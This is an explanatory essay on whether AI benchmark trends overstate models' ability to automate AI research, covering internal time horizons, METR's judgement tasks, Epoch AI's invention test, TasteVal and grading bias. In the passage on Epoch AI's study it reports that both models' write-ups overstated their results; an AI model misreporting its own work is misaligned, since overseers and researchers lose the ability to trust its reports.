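In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) argues that benchmark trends greatly exaggerate what AI can do in real research. He finds that the time horizons implied by benchmarks at 80% success are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. The horizons in the original *AI 2027* scenario are more than 110 times as long as either company's. Naam takes Google's data from the model card for Gemini 4 Argon.

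Naam estimates benchmark horizons by converting scores on Epoch AI's capability index, not from METR measurements. The conversion gives 26.7 hours for the best models on 1 September. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 177 times Google's, so the internal horizons must be about 12 minutes and 9 minutes. The OpenAI figure is fairly close to the 16 minutes calculated above. If Naam used the same internal horizons for his lower ratios, the benchmark horizons for the two companies' own models are between 6 and 7 hours.

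One of the three objections he responds to is that the capability index may be the wrong measure. METR's results suggest that the index isn't the main problem, because the gap is about as large without it. The reported 50% horizon for models such as GPT-6 Astra is about a 40-hour working week. If their success falls with task length as steeply as GPT-5's did, that corresponds to an 80% horizon of 7.3 hours, which is 36 times Naam's figure for OpenAI and 27 times the 16-minute estimate.

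Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead, which could help explain why the ratios are about four times larger for the best models on 1 September than for each company's own models. It can't explain the ratios of 33 and 41, which compare a company's internal results with benchmark estimates for its own models. A direct check would require similar data from Anthropic, which Naam criticises for publishing less than OpenAI. Anthropic reports that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. This share can't be converted into a time horizon, because "led" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, and the ratings come partly from Claude itself.

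The remaining objection is that some delegated tasks may be impossible. A researcher might ask an agent to find a bug that doesn't exist, or to make an unworkable idea work. If a fifth of all tasks are impossible, even a perfect agent can complete only 80% of them. Under that assumption, OpenAI's October success rates on the possible tasks would be 57.5% and 44%, and the 80% horizon would rise from 16 to 44 minutes, which would reduce a ratio of 33 to about 12. Impossible tasks could therefore explain much of the gap only if they are common, and even then a large gap would remain.

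The two measures may also count different people's hours, which could matter even more. METR measures a task by how long it takes someone new to the project. On METR's own software, its contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as experienced staff. OpenAI's estimates might describe a researcher who already knows the code. If so, converting them to a newcomer's hours would reduce a ratio of 33 to between about 2 and 7. OpenAI says only that it estimates the time "a human" would take, so it is hard to know how much of this correction applies.

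METR also expects time horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable work. A ratio of 33 is therefore compatible with METR's chart, but a serious problem for anyone who uses the chart to predict when AI research will be automated. Closing the gap would take five doublings, which is 18 months if internal horizons double every 3.6 months and about two years if they double every five months.

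Naam adds that the gap is growing, but how fast depends on the success rate he uses. If benchmark horizons doubled every 3.6 months, they grew 3.9-fold between March and October. OpenAI's internal horizon grew 2.6-fold at 50% success, so the gap widened by about half. At 80% success the internal horizon grew only 1.3-fold, so the gap tripled. The comparison at 50% is more reliable because it depends less on extending the curve.

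### METR's tests of judgement

Researchers also have to judge what is worth doing and whether an argument is good. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues published results on tasks that require this kind of judgment, alongside METR's new time-horizon suite. Newsroom America describes two of the tasks. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

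The first task is close to real research, because designing evaluations is METR's own job. But a score of zero is weaker evidence if the researchers scored only a few designs. With ten designs, the true share of useful ones could still be as high as 26%, compared with about 6% for 50 designs. Experienced researchers also have many ideas that their colleagues reject, so the result would be easier to interpret alongside a score for human designs under the same conditions.

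A score of zero also gives forecasters no trend to extend. Phuong and colleagues divided self-replication tasks into milestones to address this problem. METR could similarly ask its staff how many hours of work each design would need to become useful. If that number fell from one model to the next, it would show progress before any design passed.

The philosophy task is further from AI research, although it also requires judging reasoning without an answer key. Someone still has to decide which scores are right. If the standard is other people's opinions of the arguments, a model could lose points for sound judgements that differ from theirs.

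Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, told MIT Technology Review that he welcomed the move to more creative evaluations and was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks.

### Inventing methods and choosing experiments

Three other studies from 2026 tested larger parts of the research process, and they disagree about how good models are at it.

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human-developed one they had not seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated their results. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task, even though they already knew of the method.

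Keeping the answer secret makes this a good test of invention, but the test goes out of date quickly. Once the method is public, newer models may learn about it in training, and evaluators then need another unpublished discovery. The standard is also demanding, because the method became the target only after it had worked. Most researchers given the same problem would probably fail to match it. A fairer comparison would give the same problem and budget to human researchers who hadn't seen the answer either.

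In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two research questions from unpublished work. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. Two attempts are too few to estimate the success rate, since an agent that succeeds half the time would still fail both one time in four. The study is more informative about what benchmarks can miss, because one that checked only whether the code ran would have recorded two successes.

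The third study, *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026), points the other way. It tested "research taste", the ability to choose informative experiments. On eight open-ended AI research tasks, a model designed experiments, a fixed coding agent ran them, and the model drew conclusions. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with experimental compute as the best human attempt on each task. Models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. At that rate, models would have matched the best human attempts about three and a half months before reaching Opus 5.5's level.

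This is strong evidence that models can do more than carry out other people's plans. However, the experts who set the human baseline may have been at a disadvantage compared with researchers who have worked on one problem for years.

Some of the disagreement probably comes from differences in the models and tasks. Opus 5.5 is newer than the two models that failed Epoch AI's test. *TasteVal* supplies the research question, and a fixed coding agent does the engineering, so the model mainly has to choose the next experiment and gets feedback on that choice fairly soon. In Epoch AI's task, a model could choose sensible experiments at every step without ever arriving at the method. The task for METR's designers was different from both, because they had to come up with something other researchers would want.

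### Tasks that a program can grade

A common explanation for these results is that tasks that are easy to use in benchmarks are also easy to train on. Evaluators need a program to score thousands of attempts, and developers need one to reward the model's successes during reinforcement learning. Newsroom America reports that this kind of training has driven gains in coding and mathematics, where programs can check solutions, but is harder to apply when success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. On one computer, a model can practise a task more than 1,000 times a day if each check takes a minute, but can try only 12 research directions a year if each takes a month to evaluate.

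Naam says that mechanical grading biases benchmarks towards "cut and dry" tasks. Even if benchmarks leave out messy work, their scores might still rise at the same pace as general ability. The bias gets worse if developers also train on the kind of task that benchmarks contain, because scores can then rise faster than ability at everything else.

The most direct evidence comes from METR (2025), which scored the same work in two ways. METR gave agents 18 issues from two large open-source software projects, which the projects' maintainers had resolved in 20 minutes to four hours each. It scored the solutions with the original authors' tests and also reviewed them by hand. Agents often wrote working code that a maintainer could not have accepted without further changes. They did worse in the hand review even though METR had chosen only issues with automatic tests, so the difference could be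 larger for work that can't be tested automatically. The results from METR's judgement tasks and from Kirgis and colleagues fit the same pattern.

However, this explanation is incomplete. A program can measure how much a training method improves a model, yet both models did badly on Epoch AI's task. Slow and expensive feedback may be part of the reason, but the task also required a new idea. Programs can also usually test whether inference code is correct and fast, yet OpenAI's agents still fail at three-quarters of the complex tasks of this kind. Models are also far weaker at computer tasks that depend on seeing the screen, including many that a program can check.

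Some evidence also goes against the prediction that AI performance should improve faster on benchmark tasks than on research work inside AI companies. In METR's first time-horizon paper, success rates rose about equally fast on messy and tidy tasks. Those tasks were all scored automatically, though, and developers have since done much more reinforcement learning, so the pattern may have changed. OpenAI's internal time horizon at 50% success has grown more slowly than METR's recent trend, as the explanation predicts, but this is weak support because the mix of delegated tasks has been changing.

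Evaluators could separate the possible causes by building pairs of tasks that require the same knowledge and take the same people equally long, but where a program can grade only one task in each pair. Experts would grade both tasks without knowing which solutions came from a model. If models did much worse on the tasks a program can't grade, and the difference grew from one generation of models to the next, that would be good evidence that training on automatically graded tasks is the cause.

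Interviews at OpenAI suggest that AI agents' weaknesses in research judgement may not last. Staff criticised the agents' judgement and complained about "AI slop". The Rundown AI reports that staff said people had come up with the GPT-6 Astra ideas they discussed, but that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped generate key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" of keeping an advantage over AI in ideas.
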